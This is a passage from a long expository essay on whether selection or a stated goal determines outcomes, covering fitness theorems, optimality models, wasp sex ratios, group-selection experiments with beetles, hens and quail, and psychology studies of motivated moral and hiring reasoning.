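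The theorem leaves out changes in each type's fitness, which in the social dilemma are large enough to make average fitness fall. When half the population defects, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring each and defectors 2.5, so the average is 2 and the variance is 0.25. If each type breeds true, defectors make up 62.5 per cent of the next generation. If the two fitnesses had stayed the same, the average would have risen by 0.125, which is the variance divided by the average, as the theorem requires. But everyone now meets more defectors, so the average falls by 0.25.

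Birch accepts the theorem but denies that its partial change is the change due to selection. Selection itself increased the number of defectors and so lowered both fitnesses. One could reply that selection would raise average fitness if the environment, including the mixture of types, stayed constant, but in the dilemma selection cannot act without changing that mixture.

Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project concerns individuals rather than averages. He proves links between changes in gene frequency and an optimisation problem in which each organism has a set of available traits and a quantity to maximise. One link is that every organism has an optimal trait if and only if there is neither "scope for selection" nor "potential for positive selection". Scope exists if organisms differ in fitness, so that some conceivable gene would change in frequency. Potential exists if selection would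 favour some available trait.

Birch objects that the absence of scope and potential is not the same as a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell population is stable although its members differ in fitness. Conversely, if everyone had one copy of the gene, all would be equally and maximally fit, and Grafen's conditions would hold. But a quarter of their children would have no copy and another quarter would have two, so average fitness would fall from 1 to 0.775 in one generation.

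Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, add that Grafen's links would hold even in a world where genetic and developmental constraints were everywhere and organisms were badly designed. The links therefore cannot justify the usual assumption in behavioural ecology that animals act as if they were maximising fitness. That assumption is a bet that many traits were available and that genetics did not block the best one, and successful research based on it would justify the bet. Okasha and Paternotte suggest using the links instead as conditions that any measure of fitness must meet. One link equates the change in each gene's frequency with the covariance between that frequency and the quantity maximised, which determines that quantity except for an added constant.

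Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" gives a reason to assume that selection will eventually optimise traits. Like a tram, a population may halt at several temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before reaching a final stop where each organism's trait is the best response to the others'. For instance, a new mutation that gave resistance to malaria without anaemia would move the sickle-cell population on from a temporary stop. But the theory applies only if such mutations occur and the environment stays the same for long enough. Birch suggests that when biologists find a trait that is close to optimal, they can infer that the conditions for maximisation probably held in its past, and look for evidence of them.

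### When there is something to maximise

The difficulty in the social dilemma is that the spread of a trait changes the environment in which other traits compete. Metz and colleagues ask when selection maximises anything at all under these conditions. They write ρ(*X*, *E*) for the long-run growth rate of a rare type with trait *X* in environment *E*, where *E* includes the other organisms. Selection has an optimisation principle if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

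ρ(*X*, *E*) has the same sign as ψ(*X*) + φ(*E*).

A single score for traits and a single score for environments must together determine whether a type increases or declines. A trait with a higher score can then survive in harsher environments, and selection favours it whichever types are already present.

In one of their examples, birds compete for 100 nest sites on an island. Each nesting bird raises three young, and half of all birds survive the winter. In spring, 0.5 × 100 × (1 + 3) = 200 birds compete for the sites, and those that don't get one die or leave. A mutant that raises five young has a one in two chance of getting a site, so its line grows by a factor of 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 1.5 a year. Once its descendants have taken over, 300 birds compete and each has a one in three chance. Selection has maximised the number of young per nest and so made the environment as bad as the birds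 can tolerate. Metz and colleagues prove that any model with an optimisation principle also has a "pessimisation principle" of this kind.

Many models have neither. No single score can rank three types that invade one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, because each would need a higher score than the type it displaces, and therefore a higher score than itself. The fruit trader's preferences failed for the same reason. A single score is also impossible for two warning colours that predators avoid only when the colours are common, because each colour, when common, can resist invasion by the other.

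In *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) require an optimisation principle to work under any constraint on the available traits, because otherwise one could calculate where evolution ends and write down any function with its maximum there. They note that such a function always exists but is "totally uninformative". Writing one is like copying the robot's twitches into its utility function. A real principle must also predict what will happen when some traits become unavailable.

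Gyllenberg and colleagues also explain why simple optimisation models often predict well although their general assumptions are wrong. At an evolutionary endpoint, each trait present maximises fitness in the environment the population has created. A biologist who measures that environment in the field can therefore hold it fixed and calculate the best trait. The same model may fail to predict how fish will evolve under a new fishing regime, because the environment will change as the fish evolve.

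### How an optimality model makes a prediction

An optimality model is such a calculation. To model a bird's clutch size, for example, a biologist first lists the possible traits, such as clutches of one to nine eggs. The biologist then specifies the trade-offs. Suppose each extra egg reduces every chick's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so that the chance in a clutch of *k* eggs is 1 − 0.1*k*. Finally, the biologist chooses a fitness measure, such as the average number of surviving chicks, *k*(1 − 0.1*k*). This is highest at five eggs, with 2.5 survivors on average, so the model predicts clutches of five.

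Now suppose that the birds lay four eggs. The biologist may say that raising chicks wears parents out, so that each egg means 0.2 fewer chicks in later years. Fitness is now *k*(1 − 0.1*k*) − 0.2*k*, and four eggs are best. But if the birds had laid three, a figure of 0.4 would have fitted just as well. In a 1979 paper, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused biologists of reasoning this way, replacing each failed adaptive story with another. They wanted biologists to also consider chance, developmental constraints and side effects of selection on other traits.

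The effect of raising more chicks on the parents' later reproduction need not be a free parameter, because biologists can measure it. They can add eggs to some nests, remove them from others, and count how many chicks the parents raise in later years. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik 2008) describes a similar study by Geoffrey Parker of male dung flies, which wait for females at cowpats. Many leave early and a few stay much longer. Parker measured how often females arrived at pats of different ages and how long males took to find a new pat. His measurements confirmed that all males had the same opportunity to reproduce, given the observed mixture of waiting times, so none could gain by leaving earlier or later.

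John Maynard Smith answered critics of optimality models in 1978. In his view, biologists who test such a model take for granted that selection has adapted the organism, and test their particular assumptions about its options, its fitness and its genetics. This reply fits the clutch example well, since a wrong prediction there leads biologists to look for a reduction in fitness that the model left out. It also means that no failed prediction will count against adaptation in general. Maynard Smith accepted that the method would be useless if organisms were not well adapted to survive and reproduce.

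Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, argues that the dispute over adaptationism combines three positions. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful, and meets so few constraints, that biologists can largely predict how organisms evolve from selection. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the central problem in biology and that selection solves it, even if most evolutionary change has other causes. Methodological adaptationism is the advice to begin research by looking for adaptations. None of these positions implies another. For example, someone could think selection is rare and still look for adaptations first, because departures from the optimum help to reveal other causes.

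Only the empirical claim is about how much fitness rules out in general, and biologists can test it. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed comparing, for many traits, a model that includes only selection with one that includes every known influence. If the selection model usually predicts about as well, empirical adaptationism is right. Godfrey-Smith would also compare the selection model with equally complex models based on other factors, such as chance or development, because more than one simple model may fit.

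Potochnik argues that most biologists who use optimality models do not need the empirical claim. In what she calls the strong use, a biologist claims that selection is the only important influence on a trait, so the prediction must match the observations exactly. In the weak use, the biologist claims only to have described selection's influence correctly, so some mismatch is acceptable. This makes the model harder to refute, because other influences can account for the mismatch, so Potochnik expects biologists to test the assumed costs and benefits separately. She also counts a model as a failure if it omits a constraint that greatly changes the outcome. For example, kangaroos might do better if they could run, but the early stages of a change from hopping to running would make them move less well, so a model that predicts running kangaroos is of little use.

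### Sons and daughters

Sex ratios show how tightly fitness can constrain a trait when a biologist knows the options and can measure the circumstances. In a large population that mates at random, selection favours equal investment in sons and daughters, because members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average. In 1967 Hamilton considered insects whose young mate where they hatch, before the daughters leave to lay eggs elsewhere. Brothers then compete with each other for mates, so extra sons add little to a mother's fitness.

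Suppose *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place. A mother passes on her genes through her daughters and through the females that her sons fertilise. If a share *x* of her eggs are sons, and the other mothers' share is *y*, her fitness is proportional to

(1 − *x*) + *x* × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*)] / [*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*].

The first term counts her daughters. The second multiplies the number of females in the place by the fraction of the males that are her sons. At a stable sex ratio, no mother can gain by choosing a different share from the rest. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero and then putting *y* = *x* gives

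*x* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*.

| Mothers laying in one place | Predicted share of sons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 per cent, meaning just enough sons to fertilise the daughters |
| 2 | 25 per cent |
| 10 | 45 per cent |

As *n* grows, the share approaches one half. If two mothers each lay 20 eggs and have five sons, each scores 15 for her daughters and 15 for her sons' matings, a total of 30. If one mother switches to ten sons, she scores 10 + (10/15) × 25 = 26.7, and if she switches to four, she scores 16 + (4/9) × 31 = 29.8.

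The formula has no adjustable penalty like the one in the clutch example, and many wasps can produce nearly any sex ratio. Fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so a mother can control the sex of each egg. (This system also makes inbred mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons, which slightly lowers the predicted share of sons, to 21 per cent for two mothers and 44 per cent for ten.) John Werren tested Hamilton's theory with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. The share of sons rose with the number of mothers, broadly as the theory predicts.

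Werren also worked out how many sons a female should produce if she finds a host that already contains another wasp's eggs. Suppose the first brood has 2 sons and 18 daughters, and all the young will hatch and mate together. If the second female lays only four eggs, her calculated fitness is highest with three sons, because they will have many unrelated females to fertilise. If she lays 20, it is highest with only four sons, since most of the extra males would compete with their brothers.

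Orzack compared this second prediction with experiments on two strains of *Nasonia* in 1986, and Potochnik reports that it fitted poorly. The observed sex ratios differed significantly from the predicted curve and varied a good deal. Orzack suggested that the second female responds to a scent left by the first, and adjusts her brood only roughly. If the first brood is small, the scent may be too faint for her to detect, so she lays mostly daughters as if the host were fresh. His explanation relies on a limit on what the wasp can sense rather than another account of why her behaviour is optimal. It could be tested by strengthening the scent without adding eggs, which should lead the second female to lay more sons.

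## Selection experiments that compare the expected result with the actual one

Hamilton derived his predicted sex ratios from stated assumptions, and Werren then checked them by counting wasps. Many biologists of the 1960s reasoned much more loosely about what selection would produce. Later experiments with beetles, hens and quail let us compare such expectations with the actual results of selection.

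### Restraint for the good of the group

In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals limit their own breeding so that their group does not use up its food. According to Sterelny's *The Return of the Group* (1996), he thought that territories, dominance hierarchies and communal breeding existed mainly to regulate numbers. He held that they evolved by group selection, in which some groups survive longer or found more new groups than others. In his account, populations without such restraints used up their resources and died out, leaving the restrained ones.

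The main objection is again the social dilemma of cooperators and defectors, which Sterelny illustrates with rabbits. Even if groups that delay breeding survive harsh winters better, a rabbit that breeds early in such a group eats the food the others have saved, so early breeding spreads within the group. The ornithologist David Lack added that restraint can benefit the individual, as in the clutch-size example.

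George Williams made the most influential criticism of group selection in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, though he did not say it was impossible. In a passage quoted in *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, he wrote that only "a theory of between-group selection" could explain adaptations that serve a group. But he wanted biologists to assume the simplest form of natural selection unless the evidence clearly showed it was not enough. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, points out that under this rule nobody may credit group selection while any lower-level explanation remains possible. The rule is a way to choose between explanations of past evolution, and it does not predict what would happen if someone selected groups deliberately.

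A small calculation shows what group selection requires. Suppose there are two groups of ten foxes. Restraint means a fox has one fewer cub, but the food it saves benefits every fox in its group. If a share *s* of a group is restrained, each unrestrained fox in it has 2 + 4*s* cubs and each restrained fox has 1 + 4*s*.

| Group | Restrained at the start | Cubs per restrained fox | Cubs per unrestrained fox | Restrained among the cubs |
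|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 per cent | 4.2 | 5.2 | 76 per cent |
| Second | 20 per cent | 1.8 | 2.8 | 14 per cent |
| Both together | 50 per cent | 3.72 | 3.28 | 53 per cent |

The share of restrained foxes falls within each group but rises overall, because most restrained foxes live in the group that does well. If each group had started with five foxes of each kind, the restrained share would have fallen to 43 per cent.

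Restraint spreads if its cost divided by its benefit is less than *F*ₛₜ, the proportion of the variation in the trait that lies between groups. This general condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule. Here the ratio is 1/4 and *F*ₛₜ is 0.36, so restraint spreads. If the groups were split 75 to 25, *F*ₛₜ would equal 1/4 and restraint would neither spread nor decline. If foxes formed groups of ten at random, *F*ₛₜ would average only about 0.1 and restraint would die out.

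In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky cites a simulation with a similar result. Altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3 per cent, and a group of pure altruists was twice as fit as a group of pure egoists. With 25 members in each group, both types persisted. Doubling either the group size or the fitness reduction eliminated the altruists.

### A conclusion in search of an argument

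Yudkowsky thinks the mathematics doesn't explain why serious biologists expected restraint. He says they began with an attractive picture of predators and prey in harmony, looked for a reason why evolution would produce it, and stopped when they found group selection. Someone who had started from the criterion would have asked how a group might keep its numbers low. Eating other animals' young is one way, and unlike restraint it does not require an animal to give up its own offspring.

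*Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses the same mistake. There, a reader objected that human societies short of resources had often enslaved their neighbours instead of limiting their own births. Yudkowsky agreed that people could think of ugly solutions, but replied that this one had not occurred to the group selectionists.

This claim is about the order in which people had their thoughts, and Yudkowsky offers no letters or drafts to support it. Wynne-Edwards also had observations to explain, since many animals do breed less than they apparently could. A biologist can start from such facts and propose the wrong mechanism without ever having wished for harmony. Yudkowsky relies instead on an experiment whose result he calls obvious in retrospect. The biologist Michael Wade selected insect populations for low numbers, and according to Yudkowsky the adults evolved to eat eggs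 and larvae, "especially female larvae".

### Wade's beetles

Wade kept many separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and counted the adults in each every 37 days. In one treatment he founded new populations from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In the control lines, the counts did not affect which populations continued.

The selected lines diverged within three or four generations. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the lines selected for high numbers averaged 178 beetles and those selected for low numbers averaged 20. Meanwhile, the controls fell from more than 200 adults to about 50.

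The fall in the controls is as informative as the difference between the selected lines. Control numbers dropped by about three quarters although nobody was selecting for small populations. The likely reason is selection within populations, which favours beetles that eat eggs because they get a meal and remove competitors of their own young, even though this shrinks the population. Selection for high numbers seems mainly to have prevented this decline, since 178 is more than three times the control figure but still below the starting one. A naturalist who found the control beetles at a quarter of their former density might have thought they were limiting their numbers for the common good.

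The experiment only partly supports the popular summary that selection for small populations produced cannibalism and not restraint. Wade's 1976 paper names fecundity, development time, body weight and cannibalism as partial causes of the differences between lines. Averaged over all the populations selected for low numbers, the beetles matched or outdid the controls on every measured trait that should contribute to population size. Their adults ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than control adults did.

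Wade solved this puzzle by examining the low populations individually. They differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits he measured. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, some developed more slowly, and some had lower fecundity, so he concluded that a population can be small for many different reasons.

An invented example shows how the averages can mislead. Suppose the number of adults is proportional to the product of the number of eggs laid, the share of young that escape cannibals, and the share that mature in time. The control populations score 1 on each factor. Three low populations each score 0.2 on a different factor and 1.4 on the other two. Each low population then has 0.2 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 0.39 times as many adults as a control population, roughly the ratio of 20 beetles to 50, but the average score of the three on every factor is 1, the same as the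 controls.

So cannibalism was one of several routes, and another was to lay fewer eggs, as one would expect from Wynne-Edwards's theory. But this does not confirm his theory, which concerns animals that adjust their breeding to the food supply, because a beetle may lay few eggs if it is feeble. A test for that kind of restraint would have to check whether the same beetles lay more eggs when flour is plentiful.

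The detail about female larvae has even less support. The version of the essay on Read the Sequences cites only Wade's 1976 paper for the experiment, and that paper does not appear to report any preference for eating females. If adults in some low populations had eaten mostly females, the sex ratio of the surviving pupae should have varied between populations, but the figures show no such variation. A result that ought to follow from a criterion still has to be observed, even when it is easy to believe, as this one is because a dead female lays no eggs. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about the group selectionists.

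His forecast of cannibalism was better than a forecast of universal restraint, but it was also too narrow. If we treat a low count of adults as the objective, several policies met it about equally well. The objective ruled out large populations but didn't determine how the beetle population would become small.

### Whether Wade selected for what Wynne-Edwards meant

*Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reader's reply to the essay, makes the opposite complaint and argues that Wade's experiment proves group selection, because a predator population that stays small through cannibalism spares its prey just as well as one that breeds less. On this reading, the beetles did what Wynne-Edwards's theory required, though not through the restrained breeding he proposed.

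The reply is right that the theory concerned food, and that cannibalism can protect food. But Wade selected populations by their number of adults on day 37. A beetle that is still a larva on that day isn't counted, although it has been eating flour for weeks. Slow development would therefore have been much less useful if the populations that left the most flour had founded the next generation. Small numbers may also be dangerous in the wild, where a population of 20 can die out through bad luck, whereas Wynne-Edwards's groups were supposed to gain by avoiding extinction.

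Wade also imposed the selection between groups himself. His results show that populations can respond quickly when only a few selected ones leave descendants. They do not show how often foxes or grouse face such severe selection in nature, which is what Williams doubted.

### Muir's hens

The criterion is less open to dispute in poultry farming, where breeders want more eggs. But hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 the animal breeder William Muir began an experiment with White Leghorns. He housed each father's daughters together in one cage and kept or rejected them as a group (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996).

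| Measure over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68 per cent | 8.8 per cent |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total mass of eggs per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

At the old laying rate, a hen living 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs, so longer survival accounts for roughly 90 of the 146 eggs gained. Muir also kept unselected control hens in single-bird cages, where they could not peck each other. Their mortality in generation 6 was 9.1 per cent, so selected hens with untrimmed beaks survived in groups about as well as unselected hens did alone.

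David Sloan Wilson, a leading advocate of group selection, gives a more dramatic account in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. By his account, Muir bred one line from the best hen in each cage and another from all the hens in the best cages. The first method produced "a nation of psychopaths" that laid fewer and fewer eggs, while the second raised output by 160 per cent. The paper *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* draws the same lesson from hens to argue that scientists should be judged by the performance of their groups.

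The 160 per cent matches Muir's figures, since 237 is 2.6 times 91. However, Muir's 1996 summary does not mention the line of psychopaths said to have been bred from the best individual hens. It describes only one selected line and the unselected control. A companion paper under the same title, by Craig and Muir (1996), compared the behaviour of the selected line, the control and a commercial strain. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, nevertheless write that individual selection from the same base population had made survival worse. They may be referring to the commercial strain, but breeders had produced that strain separately, so its hens could have differed for reasons other than the method of selection. The hens are therefore good evidence that selecting families by cage worked, but weaker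 evidence that selecting individuals does harm.

### How choosing the best can make things worse

There are good theoretical reasons to expect such harm. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, divide a hen's genetic influence into a direct effect on her own output, *D*, and a social effect on each cage mate, *S*. In a cage of *n* hens, the total effect of her genes on output is

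*D* + (*n* − 1) × *S*.

Suppose a bully lays 10 more eggs than an average hen but reduces each cage mate's output by 2, while a placid hen lays 2 fewer and raises each cage mate's output by 1. In a cage of 12, the bully's total effect on egg production is 10 − 22 = −12 and the placid hen's is −2 + 11 = 9. If one bully lives with 11 placid hens, she lays 21 eggs above the average and each of them lays only 6 above it. A breeder who selects the best individual layer therefore picks the bully, and a few generations later every hen is a bully that lays 12 eggs below the original average. A breeder who compares whole cages would choose the placid hens, because a cage of them produces 21 more eggs per bird than a cage of bullies.

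Researchers have seen such reversals in other species. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that selecting individual plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller leaves, and that selecting individual beetles for a high rate of emigration produced lines that emigrated less. A plausible explanation for the first result is that the plants with the largest leaves had been shading their neighbours, so once all the plants came from such parents, each had neighbours that shaded it more.

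The quail experiment is a cleaner comparison than the hen experiment, because both lines came from the same stock and the breeders used the same rule to choose parents. Muir and colleagues selected for weight at 43 days and counted a bird that had died by then as weighing nothing. They kept 16 birds to a cage. In one line all the birds in a cage had the same father, and in the other each had a different father. The breeders estimated each bird's genetic value partly from its relatives' records. When relatives shared a cage, those records also reflected how the cage mates treated one another, so the estimate partly depended on how well the group performed.

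Birds in family cages gained 1.30 ± 0.31 grams with each new batch of chicks, while those in mixed cages gained 0.13 ± 0.40 grams, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second half of the experiment, mortality from fighting and cannibalism was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones. This difference is statistically clear but much smaller than the improvement in Muir's hens.

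Here the researchers could also calculate what to expect. If breeders choose birds by their own weight, the direction of the response depends on the sign of

*r* × *V*ₜ + (1 − *r*) × [*V*_D + (*n* − 1) × Cov],

where *r* is the relatedness of cage mates, *V*_D is the genetic variance in direct effects, Cov is the covariance between direct and social effects, and *V*ₜ is the variance in total effects. The estimates for these quail were *V*_D = 24.6 and Cov = −1.2, which means that birds with genes for heavy growth tended to hold their cage mates back. With 16 birds in a cage, *V*ₜ comes to 222.6. The expression is then 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6 for unrelated birds and 60.6 for half-siblings. If the covariance had been −1.7, the figure for unrelated birds would have been negative, and selecting the heaviest birds would have produced lighter ones.

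After accounting for the breeding method used, Muir and colleagues predicted gains of 1.8 grams in family cages and 0.1 grams in mixed cages. Neither prediction differed significantly from the result. They could make these predictions because they had measured how the quail affected one another. From the goal of breeding heavier quail alone, they would have expected housing to make no difference.

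Biologists disagree about whether to call this group selection or kin selection, because the successful cages held relatives. Wilson regards kin selection as a form of group selection in which relatedness makes groups differ from one another. The calculation for the quail is the same under either name.

### Why the same criterion gives different results

Goodnight lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection. All found a significant response, often far larger than the classical models suggest. A more recent review, described by Indiana University, found 280 studies that support selection at more than one level, though the review cautions that journals may have received fewer reports of failures.

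The responses were strong partly because of how experimenters formed new groups. Many early models assumed that the survivors of all the successful groups mix before they form new ones. Wade instead founded each new population from a single parent population. In the fox example, mixing the cubs at random would make restraint decline. Groups that stay separate can keep diverging for generations, which gives selection between groups more variation to act on.

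The response also depends on which heritable differences already exist. Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001) report in *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* that laboratory strains of a related flour beetle have kept distinct rates of cannibalism for over two decades without selection. Cannibalism has dramatic effects on the size of their populations, so selection for low numbers could quickly favour the more cannibalistic beetles in a stock that varied in this trait. In a stock that varied only in fecundity, it would have to favour poor layers. Garland (2011) describes the same dependence in the wild, where small mammals can escape extreme temperatures by burrowing and birds can escape by flying elsewhere, which a tortoise cannot do.

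Knowing all of one species' genes may not be enough to predict the response to selection. In an experiment published in 1990, Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for the population size or emigration rate of one species. All the selected traits responded. When he housed each species alone, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. Pairing a selected species with an unselected strain of the other restored the differences in emigration but not those in population size. The change in population size therefore depended on genes in both species.

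## How people argue from a shared goal to the policy they prefer

People who argue about policy often favour one side, and an argument made to support that side can look just like an honest one. To test for this, psychologists give groups of people the same problem except for a detail that almost everyone agrees should not matter, then check whether the groups' justifications differ. If they do, something other than the stated goal is affecting the argument.

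### Changing the principle

*The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) adapts a standard dilemma in which someone can throw a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. In one version the man is called Tyrone Payton and the 100 are members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other he is Chip Ellsworth III and they belong to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names were meant to suggest a Black victim and a White one. Participants rated whether the sacrifice was justified and how far they agreed with general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. Their combined ratings formed an index of consequentialism.

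In a separate survey of 238 students, 87 per cent said that a victim's race should not affect such a decision, and the same share said so of nationality. Yet liberals endorsed consequentialism more strongly when Chip was the victim, while more conservative participants showed no reliable difference. In a later study about a military attack in Iraq that would foreseeably kill civilians, it was conservatives whose answers depended on who the victims were.

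| Scenario | Participants | Who endorsed consequentialism more, and when | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 88 | liberals, when the victim was Chip | about 1.0 |
| Overcrowded lifeboat | 176 | liberals, when the victim was Chip | about 0.5 |
| Military attack | 144 | conservatives, when the victims were Iraqi | about 0.6 |
| Military attack, after a word puzzle | 92 | people whose puzzle had patriotic words, when the victims were Iraqi | 0.7 |

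The first three differences are approximate conversions of the published regression results, for people one standard deviation more liberal or more conservative than their sample's average. The last difference is between people who had unscrambled sentences containing patriotic words and people who had unscrambled sentences containing multicultural words.

In a further study, 38 students read both trolley versions, one after the other. Liberals were again less consequentialist if they started with Tyrone, but almost everyone then treated the second victim like the first. Twenty-four students gave identical ratings both times, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.98. Liberals who had accepted sacrificing Chip also accepted sacrificing Tyrone. All 38 said that race should play no part. The principle they endorsed seems to have depended on the case they read first, but they then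 applied it to a case where they liked the result less.

In these studies the objective itself changed, because a person who will kill one to save 100 ranks outcomes differently from a person who will not. However, the index mixed general principles with verdicts on the particular case, so some of the shift may have been in the verdicts alone. The statistical evidence is also fragile. In four of the five studies the key result had a *p*-value between 0.03 and 0.05, so chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong three to five times in a hundred. The test on the 38 students appears to treat their 76 answers as independent. Counting each student once would roughly halve the test statistic, and the effect of the first name would not be statistically significant, though the consistency between answers would remain.

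A related experiment, published in 2007, reported that people judged a selfish act more leniently when they or a member of their own group had committed it. A stricter test by Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, did not reproduce the result. The failed replication doesn't refute the trolley studies, which used a different method, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on small experiments of this kind.

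### Changing the predicted consequences

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found that the more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less likely they thought it was to do any good. This held in both invented and real dilemmas. An opponent of the death penalty might say that executions would be wrong even if they deterred murder, and add that they don't deter it. A supporter can share the goal of fewer murders but believe that executions do deter them, so each can use that goal to justify the policy they prefer.

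The correlation could also arise because beliefs about consequences shape moral views. A person who learns that a punishment fails to deter may come to think worse of it. Liu and Ditto addressed this possibility with an experiment in which people read an essay on whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. The essay gave no information about costs or benefits, but it still changed what readers believed about them.

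Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call this step "factualization", meaning the construction of a factual-looking justification for a view that is really moral. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence did not support. Someone may think, for example, that a loyal friend ought to believe an accused person is innocent. A person criticised for reasoning this way may therefore defend it.

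It is also hard to show that a wish, rather than an earlier belief, has distorted someone's reading of the evidence. In most disputes the two agree, since people tend to believe that the policy they want will work. In 2011 Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross studied people in whom the two conflicted, future parents who believed that home care was better for children but intended to use day care. After reading about studies that used different methods and reached opposite conclusions, these people preferred whichever method had favoured day care, so their wishes seem to have overridden their beliefs.

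According to a reanalysis in *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), a much larger experiment with the same materials gave the opposite result. The conflicted participants preferred the method that supported home care, in line with their existing beliefs. Parents who were using day care were no more biased than people who only planned to use it. When the researchers asked some participants which method they trusted before revealing the results, those participants no longer tended to favour studies that confirmed their earlier beliefs.

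Doubting a study because it contradicts an existing belief can be reasonable. A person with good grounds for thinking that home care is better should suspect an error in a study that finds otherwise, just as most people would doubt a thermometer that showed 40 degrees in a snowstorm. An official who dismisses an inconvenient study of the minimum wage may be protecting a favourite policy or applying Bayes' rule to a confident starting belief, and an observer cannot tell which from the dismissal alone.

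### Changing the weights

Many goals combine several considerations without fixing their relative importance. An employer who wants to hire the best-qualified applicant must decide how much education counts against experience. Suppose one applicant scores 9 for education and 5 for experience, and another scores 5 and 9. If education has weight *w* and experience has weight 1 − *w*, their totals are

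5 + 4*w* and 9 − 4*w*.

The first applicant wins when the weight *w* is above one half, and the second wins when it is below. An employer who prefers one of them for some other reason can select that applicant by choosing the weight after reading the applications.

In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) report six studies on hiring and college admissions in which participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. The preference could depend on race or gender, and could favour the participant's own group or another one. In one study, men compared a male and a female applicant for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. They tended to prefer the man and gave more weight to whichever qualification he had more of. Norton and colleagues argue that this lets people discriminate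 while appearing unbiased to themselves and others.

An employer cannot justify every choice of applicant by adjusting the weights. A third applicant who scores 6 for education and 4 for experience has a total of 4 + 2*w*, which is lower than the first applicant's for every *w*. An employer who wants this applicant must dispute the scores or add another criterion, such as charm. The goal may also limit which weights the employer can defend. If the real goal is good work in the job, then a claim about the importance of education is a prediction that someone could disprove with the records of past employees.

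Uhlmann and a colleague reported a similar effect in 2005. People judging candidates for police chief gave more importance to whichever strengths the male candidate had. When Tierney and colleagues, who included Uhlmann, repeated the study with a larger sample, the candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Male evaluators slightly favoured the woman, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators favoured neither candidate. Of 194 scientists who had forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to favour the man. Evaluators who thought of themselves as highly objective had tended to choose criteria that suited male candidates in the original study, but they chose criteria that suited women in the new one.

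The reversal could be due to the small size of the first samples or to changes in attitudes to women at work over 15 years. Participants who had taken part in similar studies were also more likely to favour the woman, perhaps because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. People may still adjust weights to suit a favourite, since evaluators who called themselves objective seem to have done so, but psychologists cannot safely predict whom the adjustment will help. Norton's studies date from the same period and rest on the same idea, so the reversal weakens them too.

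### Vague facts and the need for a plausible case

Suppose an official must book the cheaper of two conference venues but would prefer the one by the sea. The inland venue costs $50,000. If the seaside venue quotes $55,000, the official cannot justify choosing it. If it quotes "between $45,000 and $65,000, depending on attendance", the official can assume it will cost $48,000 and book it without feeling that they have broken the rule, even though the middle of that range is still $55,000.

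Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, distinguishes factors people think they should consider, such as cost here, from those they want to consider but know they should not, such as the beach. He proposed that the second kind has more influence when the first is ambiguous, or "elastic", and found this in two studies set in different contexts. The official's goal and options stay the same, while the official's belief about the cost changes only within the range that the quote allows.

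Opportunism may not fully explain this, although a vague quote does make a convenient estimate harder to expose. In *Stretching the Truth*, Schweitzer and Hsee (2002) tested that explanation in experiments on people who reported information that only they had. Vaguer information led people to stretch the truth further, even when what they could gain or lose from a false report stayed constant. A pure opportunist would consider only those gains and losses, but the difference depended on how justifiable the reports seemed. The official might therefore report an expected cost of $46,000, but would probably not claim $30,000 even if nobody could check.

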